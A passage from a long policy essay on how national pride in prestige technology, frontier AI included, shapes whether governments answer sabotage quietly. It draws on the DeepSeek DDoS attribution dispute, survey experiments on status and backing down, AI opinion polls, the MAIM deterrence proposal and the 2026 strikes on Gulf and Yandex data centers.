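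XLab's findings supported a narrower claim, that all the addresses used for password guessing were American. Half of those addresses belonged to virtual private networks, which let users anywhere in the world appear to be somewhere else. The proxy traffic came mostly from the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. NSFOCUS traced 20 percent of the attacking machines it monitored to the United States, 17 percent to Britain and 9 percent to Australia, and said the attackers had used servers around the world to hide who and where they were.

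Chinese officials apply the same reasoning when it suits them. In August 2025 a Chinese industry association accused the US government of attacking China through computers in Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs endorsed the accusation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). Other attackers could use American addresses in the same way.

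The botnets make the question harder still because their operators work for hire, so identifying an operator would not identify the customer. XLab called the two involved, HailBot and RapperBot, "professional hitmen" that take orders and also attack targets in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and elsewhere. In March 2025, XLab found that RapperBot had also attacked X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, who was then working for Trump. XLab still suggested that a large organization or even a state might be supporting the botnet, according to Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025).

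American prosecutors provided part of an answer in August 2025, when they charged a 22-year-old man in Oregon with running RapperBot. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, alleged in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* that paying customers had used it against victims in more than 80 countries, including a US government network. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported that some of the best customers were extorting online businesses, including gambling operations based in China.

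The Justice Department did not publish the victims' names, but Slashdot's *Oregon Man Accused of Operating One of Most Powerful Attack 'Botnets'*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists DeepSeek among them. The accused man admitted wiping the botnet's logs about once a week, and the surviving attack data that prosecutors described begin in April 2025, so the records are unlikely to show who ordered the January attack. If the charges are true, Chinese state media were right that some of the attack had an American source, but that source was an alleged criminal whom the American government arrested.

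Some Chinese experts nevertheless saw a political motive. In early February, Guo and Ma's *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*, a set of interviews for the Chinese edition of the *Global Times*, quoted Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the security company Antiy. He said that HailBot's code contained text meant to smear China, which showed that its makers were hostile to the country. But he conceded that the people behind such botnets are hard to trace because many groups reuse the same leaked code. An expert from another company, 360, warned of "state-level adversaries" but cited only the attack's scale and organization as evidence.

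Security companies gain customers from such warnings. On January 28 the founder of 360 had publicly offered DeepSeek free protection, according to Huanqiu's *360宣布无偿为DeepSeek提供安全服务*. The experts also linked the attack to an August 2024 attack on the distributors of the popular Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. But XLab itself wrote in APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) that the botnet behind the earlier attack went quiet in September 2024 and soon returned to make money. In both cases the attackers may simply have been criminals for hire.

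### What the Chinese government did

The foreign ministry had an innocent reason for its silence in the first week. At the end of its January 27 briefing, it announced that it would hold no more until February 5 because of the Spring Festival holiday (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 27, 2025*, 2025). The attack peaked during the break.

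Spokesmen did not discuss the attack when the briefings resumed. On February 5 reporters asked mainly about Trump's new tariffs and the Panama Canal, and DeepSeek does not appear in the ministry's transcript for that day. On February 6 a South Korean reporter asked about countries that had restricted the app. According to the transcript, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised to protect the lawful rights of Chinese companies but did not mention the attack.

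On February 10 the state-run *China Daily* gave the ministry an easy opportunity to comment by asking about DeepSeek's success. The transcript shows that Guo referred specific questions to other authorities and spoke about AI in general. Officials elsewhere may have said more, but at these three briefings the ministry left the accusation to the media.

The ministry was willing to accuse Washington in other cases. On January 17, less than two weeks before the attack peaked, Guo had condemned the US government for stealing secrets through two cyberattacks and told it to stop, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM urges US to stop wrongdoing after cyberattacks revealed* (2025). Zhou's *China tells US to stop cyberattacks on tech firms* (2025) identified the victims as a materials research institute and a large technology company. In April Guo expressed grave concern over attacks on the computer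 systems of the Asian Winter Games, after a state report said the US government was probably involved, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Concerning Cyber Attacks from Abroad* (2025).

In both of those cases a state body had investigated and published a report for the spokesman to cite. The public analyses of the DeepSeek attack came from private companies, which pointed to botnets for hire. Lack of evidence may therefore be enough to explain the ministry's silence. The government may also have wanted to avoid another quarrel during tariff negotiations, or have seen no need to draw attention to an attack that had largely failed. The record does not show which of these reasons mattered most, but the ministry made no accusation even though national pride in DeepSeek was near its peak.

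State bodies also dealt with ordinary crime around DeepSeek. A national virus-analysis platform found a fake DeepSeek app that stole users' data, and in April Xi'an Jiaotong University's *“DeepSeek”仿冒 AI 工具传播木马病毒紧急风险通告* (2025) passed the warning on to students and staff. The notice described the malware and did not blame a foreign country.

### Loud media and a quiet government

State media can accuse a foreign country while the government says nothing, and the accusation and the silence may even complement each other. As with the hole in the space station, patriotic readers had someone to blame, and officials made no charge that they would have to act on. Unlike with the open secrets that Carson studied, though, nobody had established that what the public "knew" was true.

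The Chinese coverage also encouraged readers to see better defense as the right response. XLab's experts said in the *Global Times* that the country's top priority was to strengthen its cybersecurity, and Xiao said that both DeepSeek and *Black Myth: Wukong* had withstood the attacks. A reader could be angry at the United States and still feel that China had prevailed, without expecting the government to retaliate.

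This was easy because little was lost. DeepSeek's app remained popular, its model was already on computers around the world, and a flood of traffic destroys nothing. No poll shows whether Chinese people believed the accusation or wanted a stronger response, so the lack of visible protest is only weak evidence that silence did the government no harm. An attack that wiped out months of training or burned down a data center would be much harder to present as a compliment. After months of naming an enemy, the same newspapers might then have led readers to expect revenge that the government did not want to take. Chinese officials could order the newspapers to change their tone, which a democratic government could not do.

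## Experiments on national status and leaders who do not act

Survey experiments can, in principle, isolate the effect of pride, which historical comparisons such as the one between Iran and Syria cannot do. Researchers write versions of a story that differ in one detail, randomly assign each respondent one version, and compare the average answers. If the averages differ by more than chance would produce, the detail made the difference. The main weakness is a lack of realism, because respondents spend a few minutes judging an invented leader and lose nothing by being harsh.

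### Hearing a promise in talk of decline

Schulman, who used Kennedy's presidency to argue that status framing traps leaders, also tested the idea in two experiments. In June and July 2023, he asked 2,283 American adults to read about a candidate in a future presidential election who wanted to improve either the armed forces or technological innovation. The candidate tied the issue to American decline in one version of each story and did not mention decline in the other, and did not promise to do anything in either version.

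Respondents then said whether they had heard a promise to raise spending. Talk of decline raised the share who had heard one from 42.5 to 48.6 percent among those who read about technology, and from 49.2 to 57.3 percent among those who read about the military. It also made people slightly more confident that the candidate would get the money approved. The estimated chance rose from 53.5 to 56.1 percent for technology and from 57.3 to 59.6 percent for the military, though these two differences were statistically significant only by a loose standard. When explaining their answers in their own words, respondents who had read about decline were less likely to mention broken promises or lying politicians, which Schulman takes as a sign that the candidate seemed more sincere.

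So some voters will hear a commitment the leader never made, which could expose the leader to an audience cost. But the effect is modest, because more than two in five respondents heard a promise about technology even without a mention of decline. In addition, the promise they heard was to spend money, and a voter who expects more spending on laboratories does not necessarily expect revenge on a saboteur.

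Schulman also tested fear of falling behind rather than pride in success. He argues that warnings of decline work well because people notice and remember bad news more than good. Governments often promote prestige programs by celebrating them, as Iran did every April, and celebration without such warnings might create weaker expectations.

### When the leader does nothing

In September 2023 Schulman showed 933 other people the technology story with the talk of decline and told them what the candidate did after winning. Some read that the new leader followed through. Others read that the leader did not. In these versions, the leader either offered no excuse, blamed the other party, said the country was really falling behind in education or in military strength, or said technology should not be a contest and countries should cooperate. President Lyndon Johnson gave the last excuse in 1965,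 when he said it was "really a mistake to regard space exploration as a contest".

Respondents rated the leader from 0 to 100 on qualities such as strength, honesty, competence and patriotism. On strength, leaders who followed through scored 41 points higher than those who turned to cooperation, and appealing to cooperation worked no better than giving no excuse. Blaming the other party or switching to another field helped a little. Schulman found the same pattern when he asked about the leader's overall favorability, chances of reelection and likely legacy.

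A gap of 41 points is very large, but it does not measure the cost of status framing, because everyone in the September experiment read the talk of decline. Schulman varied what the leader did and which excuse the leader gave. To find what the framing adds, he would also have needed groups who read the same stories without it:

**Extra penalty from framing = (rating for acting − rating for inaction, with framing) − (rating for acting − rating for inaction, without framing)**

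The September experiment measures only how much voters penalize a leader for neglecting an issue framed as a matter of national status. Voters might rate a leader 41 points weaker for neglecting any issue the leader had campaigned on, in which case the framing would add nothing.

The earlier experiment allows a rough estimate of the missing number, which is how much talk of decline adds to the penalty for inaction. Suppose that only people who hear a promise penalize a leader for inaction, and that talk of decline matters only because it leads more people to hear one. In that experiment, it raised the share who heard a promise from 42.5 to 48.6 percent, so about an eighth of those people heard one because of the framing. An eighth of the 41-point penalty is about 5 points. The added penalty would be zero if people who hear no promise penalized the leader just as much. It could exceed 5 points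 if talk of decline also makes people angrier about a promise they would have heard anyway. This calculation combines two different samples, but it suggests that most of the 41 points could be ordinary disappointment with a leader who did nothing.

Inaction in these stories meant failing to improve American technology. No foreign state had damaged anything, so respondents were not judging a leader who declined to retaliate. A government that rebuilt a sabotaged program and gave it more money would arguably be following through in Schulman's sense, even if it never mentioned the saboteur. Kennedy similarly responded to Gagarin's flight by investing more in the American space program, although no one had sabotaged it.

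### Blame for lost standing

Voters may also punish leaders for a loss of status itself. According to Schulman, *International Status Concerns and Domestic Support for Political Leaders* (Powers and Renshon, 2023) found that the public punishes presidents for incidents that reduce the country's status. Schulman's own evidence that status affects a leader's support is less direct, because it concerns campaign speeches rather than events.

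But the finding concerns a different penalty from the one leaders face for staying silent. If voters blame a president because the nation has lost standing, the president may suffer whether or not anyone retaliates. Retaliation would reduce that blame only if voters thought it restored the nation's standing.

Such blame gives a leader a reason to hide the damage, because voters cannot blame a president for a loss they never hear about. This supports one part of the rival hypothesis, that pride leads governments to conceal more.

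### Leaders who fear losing status

A leader may insist on responding to a setback for personal reasons, whatever voters think. Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, tested whether fear of losing status makes people keep putting money into a failing investment. In the fall of 2010 he recruited 77 senior officials and military officers, mostly American, from an executive program at Harvard, and 64 Boston-area adults of similar age and education.

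Renshon first had participants write a short essay. Some imagined a situation at work in which they might lose status in their colleagues' eyes, others imagined gaining it, and the rest described a typical day. They then played a computer game with real money. Each player began with half of an island and $10, in the form of 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On every turn the player could stop and keep the remaining money or send up to 15 soldiers to try to capture more land. Taking the whole island would have won $200, but Renshon had set up the game so that players lost ground every round. He used the money players wasted before they gave up to measure how willing they were to persist in a losing effort.

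Writing about losing status made participants feel lower in status and value status more. Across Renshon's whole sample, it did not significantly increase what they spent in the game. But among people who wrote about losing status, those with little authority tended to spend more than average, and those with a lot of authority tended to spend less. Among those who wrote the ordinary essay, power made no detectable difference to spending. The pattern was clearest when Renshon measured power by how many people participants had managed or how powerful they felt, and weaker when he compared the Harvard group with everyone else.

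Renshon concludes that fear of losing status causes people to persist with a failing policy and that power protects them from this effect. The first claim is stronger than his overall result supports. The experiment used three essays and two kinds of participant, which made six groups averaging fewer than 25 people each, so the finding about power also needs repeating with a larger sample.

The experiment threatened a person's standing at work, while a setback to a prestige program threatens a nation's standing. Renshon argues that leaders identify with their country closely enough to feel its losses as their own, and admits that his results would overstate the effect if leaders feel those losses less. He also points out that power is relative and that leaders have often believed, rightly or wrongly, that their state was in decline, so presidents and ministers may find an embarrassment hard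 to ignore even though they have far more power than most people. If he is right, a leader who feels strong can leave sabotage unanswered more easily than one who already fears falling behind. The same fear could make a leader keep spending on a damaged program after it had stopped being worthwhile.

### Reasons that voters accept

Other experiments have found ways for leaders to hold back with less public disapproval, even after making a threat. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf surveyed Americans during the presidential transition after the 2016 election. Respondents judged a leader who threatened another country and then backed down. Depending on the version, the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or "The President".

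Trump lost support when he backed down, by as much among Republicans as among Democrats. But both Trump and Obama lost less when they said that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this explanation from Trump, although they doubted his credibility. A leader who vowed to punish any attack on a national program and then backed down could therefore recover some of the lost support by briefly explaining that the decision was in the national interest.

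In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) studied the same problem in China, where analysts often say that nationalist opinion leaves the government little room to back down. They ran a survey experiment there in 2015 about an imaginary conflict with Japan and identified four ways leaders might calm the public enough to back down. The table compares these with the results from the United States.

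| What the leader says or does | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the contest a mistake and turns to cooperation | United States (Schulman) | No better than no excuse |
| Blames the other party | United States (Schulman) | Slightly less damage |
| Says the country is really falling behind in another field | United States (Schulman) | Slightly less damage |
| Says that backing down is in the national interest | United States (Evers and colleagues) | Smaller loss of support |
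| Threatens economic sanctions instead of using force | China (Quek and Johnston) | May calm the public |
| Appeals to the country's peaceful identity | China (Quek and Johnston) | May calm the public |
| Stresses the economic costs of war | China (Quek and Johnston) | May calm the public |
| Accepts United Nations mediation | China (Quek and Johnston) | May calm the public |

The researchers asked different questions, so the table cannot be used to rank the excuses. The results do suggest why the appeal to cooperation did so badly. The leader in Schulman's experiment had won an election by warning of decline and then told voters that there was no race. A leader who cites the national interest does not have to retract an earlier claim. An appeal to China's peaceful identity gives people a different reason to be proud, and sanctions give them visible action.

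A leader could use several of these after sabotage. Sanctions are probably the easiest because they punish the attacker without force, but the leader would have to name the attacker, which makes the response less quiet. The four Chinese strategies and the appeal to the national interest all require the leader to talk about the dispute. They help a government that admits an attack and declines to retaliate, but not one that calls the damage an accident.

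Opinion in these experiments is also more flexible than street protests suggest. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese public opinion, concludes that citizens weigh the costs of a conflict, and that their support for hawkish policies can shrink enough to give leaders an incentive to back down. But it finds that popular nationalism during the 2012 dispute over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, reduced China's imports and direct investment from Japan. Angry citizens may therefore punish a foreign country themselves, whatever their government does.

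A government could make matters worse by asking its people to consider why the other side felt threatened. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, which summarizes its researchers' work, describes parallel experiments in China and the United States in which taking the other side's point of view could backfire when people felt their identity or goals were threatened. A prestige program is tied to national identity, so citizens might resent hearing that the saboteur had acted out of fear.

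The attacker's words also affect how the public reacts. Quek and Johnston found that American military threats may make the Chinese public more hostile and prevent leaders from calming a crisis. Trager (2024) explains how in *A Preference for War*. People judge a settlement partly by whether it seems fair, and a leader is sometimes most popular after accepting an equal division of what is in dispute. When a foreign leader speaks belligerently, the same compromise seems imposed on the country, and leaders gain more at home from fighting. Neither experiment involved sabotage, but the reasoning matches Israel's decision not to boast about bombing Syria's reactor, and it gives a saboteur who wants to avoid retaliation good reason to stay quiet too.

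### Do publics really care about status?

Some scholars doubt that international status has the power assumed in these experiments. Jonathan Mercer, a political scientist, argued in *The Illusion of International Prestige* (2017) that people take their own pride in a national success as proof that foreigners are impressed, while foreigners usually explain the success away. On this view, governments spend heavily to win admiration that they seldom receive.

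*The Possibilities and Limits of International Status* (2024), which used surveys to examine whether giving foreign aid improves a country's standing, provides some support for this. It found that such actions may raise a country's status among its peers but probably do not change the global hierarchy. This conclusion is less sweeping than Mercer's, since a rise among one's peers is still a gain.

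Mercer's argument is mainly a warning to governments that seek prestige abroad. It does not show that citizens are indifferent to it. If the illusion of prestige comes from citizens' pride, that pride is still real, and voters could punish a leader who seemed to let the nation be humiliated, even if no foreigner thought less of it.

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent raised a different problem in a review article, *The Status of Status in World Politics* (2021). They argued that the usual definition of status hides contradictions between honor and standing, and that scholars may have overlooked how status can help states avoid conflict. The first point applies directly to sabotage. Schulman's respondents read about a loss of standing, in which a country falls behind its rivals. A foreign state that secretly wrecks a laboratory slows the country down and also insults it. People might care little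 about losing a place in a ranking and still be furious about the insult, as some of the Iranian survey answers suggest. An experiment on decline would then underestimate the demand for a response, but the anger would have little to do with the program's prestige.

If a country's people are proud of its reputation for responsibility, a calm response can be a source of status, which helps leaders who want to show restraint. Quek and Johnston's appeal to China's peaceful identity rests on much the same idea.

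A third objection is that voters care more about a leader's perceived competence than about how the leader manages the nation's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, reports this finding from research carried out with the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis. Evers and colleagues read the evidence differently and say that studies consistently find disapproval of leaders who put the country's credibility at risk.

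The two readings are hard to separate, because a leader who threatens and then retreats may look both unreliable and incompetent, as may Schulman's leaders who won office by warning of decline and then did nothing. But the difference would matter a great deal after sabotage. Voters who care about reputation would want other countries to see theirs strike back, while voters who care about competence would want to know why security was poor and how soon the program would recover. A leader could satisfy the second group without responding to the attacker, but would probably anger them if a cover-up came to light.

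Schulman's results partly answer the sceptics. People who read a proposal that mentioned national decline were more likely to see it as a promise than people who read the same proposal without that mention, so the reference to status changed what they expected. Powers and Renshon's finding goes further, because it links status to support for the president. Neither result shows that status matters more to voters than competence, cost or safety. Politicians' use of the theme is also poor evidence. Schulman cites research on the British parliament in which talk of decline peaked when the country's relative wealth was stagnant rather than falling quickly.

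### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied both national pride in a program and a government's response to its sabotage. Schulman varied status framing without an attack, then varied the leader's response without varying the framing. Evers and colleagues and Quek and Johnston studied leaders backing down in open disputes. The experiments in *Responding to Uncertainty* examined late discovery and doubtful attribution of covert attacks.

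Research on cyberattacks comes close to addressing one half of the question. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) reports a study in which Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack. Pressure for a harsher response grew with the severity of the attack, but support for escalation was conditional. A secret cyberattack would match this preference, but voters could not credit a government for an operation they did not know about. Powers and Jackson Tilley have also written a working paper on foreign attacks on space-based assets and public support for retaliation. Countries have long pursued prestige through space programs, but few people take pride in a particular communications satellite.

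A direct test could use four versions of a story in which a foreign state secretly damages a large technology program and the public finds out. Half of the respondents would first read that the government had for years presented the program as proof of national greatness, and the other half that it was an ordinary research project. Within each half, some would read that the government retaliated publicly, and the rest that it said little and repaired the damage. If pride makes people less willing to accept a quiet response, saying little should lose the leader more support when the program had been presented as proof of national greatness.

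Such an experiment would need a large sample because it compares two differences. If the extra penalty were 5 points on a 100-point scale and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 3,100 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is more than three times as many as took part in Schulman's September experiment. A smaller study could easily miss a penalty that exists.

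Researchers would also need to separate the effect of national pride from that of a program's perceived importance. Respondents may want a stronger response to an attack on a celebrated program because they assume it is bigger, more expensive or more vital to national security than an ordinary one. Every version of the story should therefore give the same cost, purpose and damage. Another version, in which the government retaliates secretly and a newspaper later reveals it, would show whether voters care about punishing the attacker or about seeing the government do it publicly.

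## Frontier AI as a source of national pride and the cost of a quiet response to sabotage

No experiment has directly tested pride and sabotage, so the nearest substitutes are polls about AI, a series of attacks on data centers in 2026, and an analysis of each step by which the damage could lead to a leader losing support. Much depends on whether people see AI as a national project, as their governments have urged them to.

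### What governments say about AI

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on his first full day back in office, beside executives of the companies that were to fund it. He called it a declaration of confidence in America's potential. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan refers to the American victory in the space race and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). That November Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project.

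The space race and the Manhattan Project are very different models for a government that might have to respond to sabotage. NASA ran Apollo in public, so everyone saw its failures. The Manhattan Project could have lost a reactor without voters hearing of it. Frontier AI companies combine publicity and secrecy. They publicize their model releases heavily but seldom say what they are training, where, or how far along the training is.

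China announced its ambitions earlier. Barnhart notes that its July 2017 national strategy aimed for a major breakthrough in basic AI theory by 2025 and world leadership by 2030. The announcement risked provoking the United States into spending more, so it made little sense for a state that wanted only a military advantage. Barnhart suggests that such declarations also build confidence at home and make the country look like a serious challenger abroad. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, and a rival would find it hard to derail those targets by destroying a single building.

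### Whether the public agrees

In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 American adults to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public strongly shares the administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

A later survey found less intense feeling about American leadership in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43 percent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important. Support had not necessarily fallen, because a 6 on RAND's scale may mean no more than "somewhat important" on Pew's. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54 percent versus 34 percent), and people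 aged 65 and over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56 percent versus 26 percent).

Fear of losing the AI race is common but seldom strong. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) reports a survey in which six in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about foreign nations winning. Only 16 percent were extremely concerned, and 30 percent were not concerned at all.

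Americans also disagree about who is ahead, and the results differ greatly between polls. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a Politico article, reports on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Just over half of the American respondents thought the United States was dominant. The full American result, reported in Futurism, is quite different from Pew's.

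| Who leads in AI? (Americans, 2026) | Pew Research Center | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 12% | 51% |
| China | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | – |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

Public First's three answers add up to 100 percent, so its respondents apparently had no option to say the countries were equal. That explains only part of the gap. If everyone who told Pew that the countries were equal had chosen the United States instead, the share choosing the United States would still have been only 30 percent. The rest must come from differences in wording and sampling, which can sway people who have no firm opinion. The leader in AI is less obvious to the public than the leader in space was in 1961, when the Soviet Union put a man into orbit.

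It would be hard to wound people's pride in leading if they think their country is already behind. But they might see sabotage as the reason it is behind, which would make them angrier. Americans would find little reassurance in foreign opinion. In 11 of the 15 countries, including Britain, France and Canada, most people saw China as the leader, although The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* adds that China was not the country they trusted most.

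### Pride in a private company's model

None of these polls measured whether Americans were proud of their country's AI, but other answers suggest that many are not. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55 percent of the 1,397 adults surveyed in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Eighty percent were concerned about AI and 35 percent were excited. Seventy-six percent trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Sixty-five percent opposed building an AI data center in their own community, most often because of electricity costs, and 24 percent supported it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in its June survey that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

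This distrust does not rule out pride. For nearly all of the 1960s, most Americans thought Apollo cost too much, but many of them surely cheered the landing. Someone who has campaigned against a data center might still be furious if a foreign state burned it down.

But Apollo was a government program with astronauts whom people knew by name, while frontier AI models belong to companies that compete with each other, charge for their products and build some of their data centers abroad. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a threat that Apollo did not pose. People can admire an AI company, or use its product every day, without feeling that it represents them.

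National pride in AI could still develop quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek went from obscurity to being a source of national pride in China within days. Barnhart expects that if AI becomes the focus of a prestige race, politicians in both countries will press scientists for more visible applications, which are easier for ordinary people to be proud of than technical test scores.

### A proposal to deter by sabotage

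*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can stop each other from seizing a dominant lead in AI by threatening to disable any project that comes too close. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang headed Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a rival's training runs. It could then turn to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to bombing the data centers.

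The proposal is mainly about what governments know and fear, with little about voters. But covert sabotage can serve as a limited warning only if the victim's leaders can choose not to retaliate. If their public forces them to, an attack meant to slow one training run could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that no one misreads them. Officials could explain these steps to each other privately. If they explained them publicly, people would know that foreign states were ready to sabotage AI projects, and might suspect foreign sabotage after every unexplained failure at an AI company. Publicity might make the threat more credible, but it might also make it harder to stay silent after someone carried it out.

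Critics have focused on other problems, two of which affect how the public might react. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that states cannot observe AI progress well enough to know when to strike. A state that misjudged a rival might attack a project that nobody in the rival country thought was dangerous, and an attack that looks unprovoked is harder to forgive. Others doubt that sabotage would delay a developer for long, since the developer can keep copies of its models and move work to other machines. If they are right, the targeted country's leader could more easily persuade voters that little was lost.

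### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In the first days of the war that began on February 28, 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon Web Services' data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone damaged a third data center in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war, and that they interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps in the region.

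Amazon initially said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one center, then named drone strikes as the cause a day later, on March 2, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). That first statement was accurate but vague, and Amazon may not have known more. The company advised customers to move their work elsewhere. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes the disruption as local and limited.

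Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site because of its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, though Kahn notes that the US military did run some of its work on AWS, including an AI model for certain intelligence tasks. The company admitted a commercial loss but said nothing that would have made the damage look like a national setback.

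The host governments tried to control the news. After a strike in April, Bahrain's interior ministry said that crews were fighting a fire at a company's site but did not name the company. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a source who told the *Financial Times* it was Amazon. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, however, publicly took credit for hitting Amazon in Bahrain and the software company Oracle in Dubai, according to a statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

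Dubai's government dismissed the Oracle story as "fake news", according to Ata and Hilotin's *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*. Two days later it said that debris from an intercepted projectile had hit the front of an Oracle office building. GDELT Cloud's *Debris from intercepted Iranian projectile hits Oracle office in Dubai* (2026) lists the incident as minor. Both statements could be true, since an office building is not a data center, but residents had no safe way to check. Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026) explains that the UAE's attorney general had warned people in March not to photograph or share images of damage. Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026) reports that by April 8 the UAE had announced at least 375 arrests over such posts and other online material.

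The lack of protest in the Gulf is therefore almost no evidence of what people there felt. In the United States, where people could speak freely, the reports about Amazon covered customers, repairs and whether data centers need missile defenses, and described no public demand for revenge. But American aircraft were already bombing Iran, so nobody could complain that the government had left the attacks unanswered.

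The threat continued after the strikes. In April the Revolutionary Guards released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate's campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites, and that the Abu Dhabi project was reportedly under review.

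### Yandex and Russia's "sovereign" AI

Russia's government has tied AI more closely to national independence. President Vladimir Putin wants Russia to have its own "sovereign" AI infrastructure and standards, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky openly described them as an answer in kind.

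Ukraine hit the sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that these machines run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. The think tank expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind. According to The Moscow Times, the facilities Ukraine struck in October, including one belonging to the bank Sber, accounted for about 11 percent of Russia's data-center capacity. The newspaper cites an estimate that full repairs could take six months.

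Ordinary Russians first noticed the loss of everyday services. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes major disruption to daily life, and the Council on Foreign Relations says that people had trouble with email, payments and maps. Many may never have connected these problems with the country's AI ambitions. If a data center supports both consumer services and AI, observers can easily mistake anger about lost services for wounded national pride.

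In August, after strikes on warehouses of the online retailer Ozon, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Kyiv was feeling Russia's responses every day and night, according to Meduza (2026). A government at war can thus answer people who want revenge for attacks on private companies by presenting retaliation it had already planned as a response to the new loss. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Deep in Russia Grow Public Alarm* observes that Russians under drone attack, who cannot influence the Kremlin, direct their anger at Ukraine or at regional officials.

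The Iranian and Ukrainian attacks both took place during wars, and the attackers claimed at least some of them. A government that suffers secret sabotage in peacetime has no existing bombing campaign to point to, but it has a better chance of keeping the damage quiet.

### Would the public find out?

The AWS and Yandex attacks became public immediately because customers lost service. A data center that only trains new models has no outside customers, so if a saboteur ruined months of work there, nobody outside the company would notice for some time.

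Laws on reporting AI incidents would not necessarily reveal sabotage. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to a state emergency office and are exempt from the state's public-records law. The reporting law counts theft of or tampering with a model's weights as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A saboteur who spoiled a training run without hurting anyone might not trigger a report.

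Investors have a stronger claim to information. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds. A privately held company has more freedom, but its investors would want to know why a promised model was late.

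Leaks are the greatest threat to secrecy. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 unnamed sources told Reuters that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. If the Air Force cannot keep such a breach out of the news, a company whose engineers often change employers has little chance of keeping one secret for years. Delaying discovery may be enough, though, because the earlier experiments on covert attacks found that late discovery reduces support for retaliation.

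### Could the damage pass as a technical fault?

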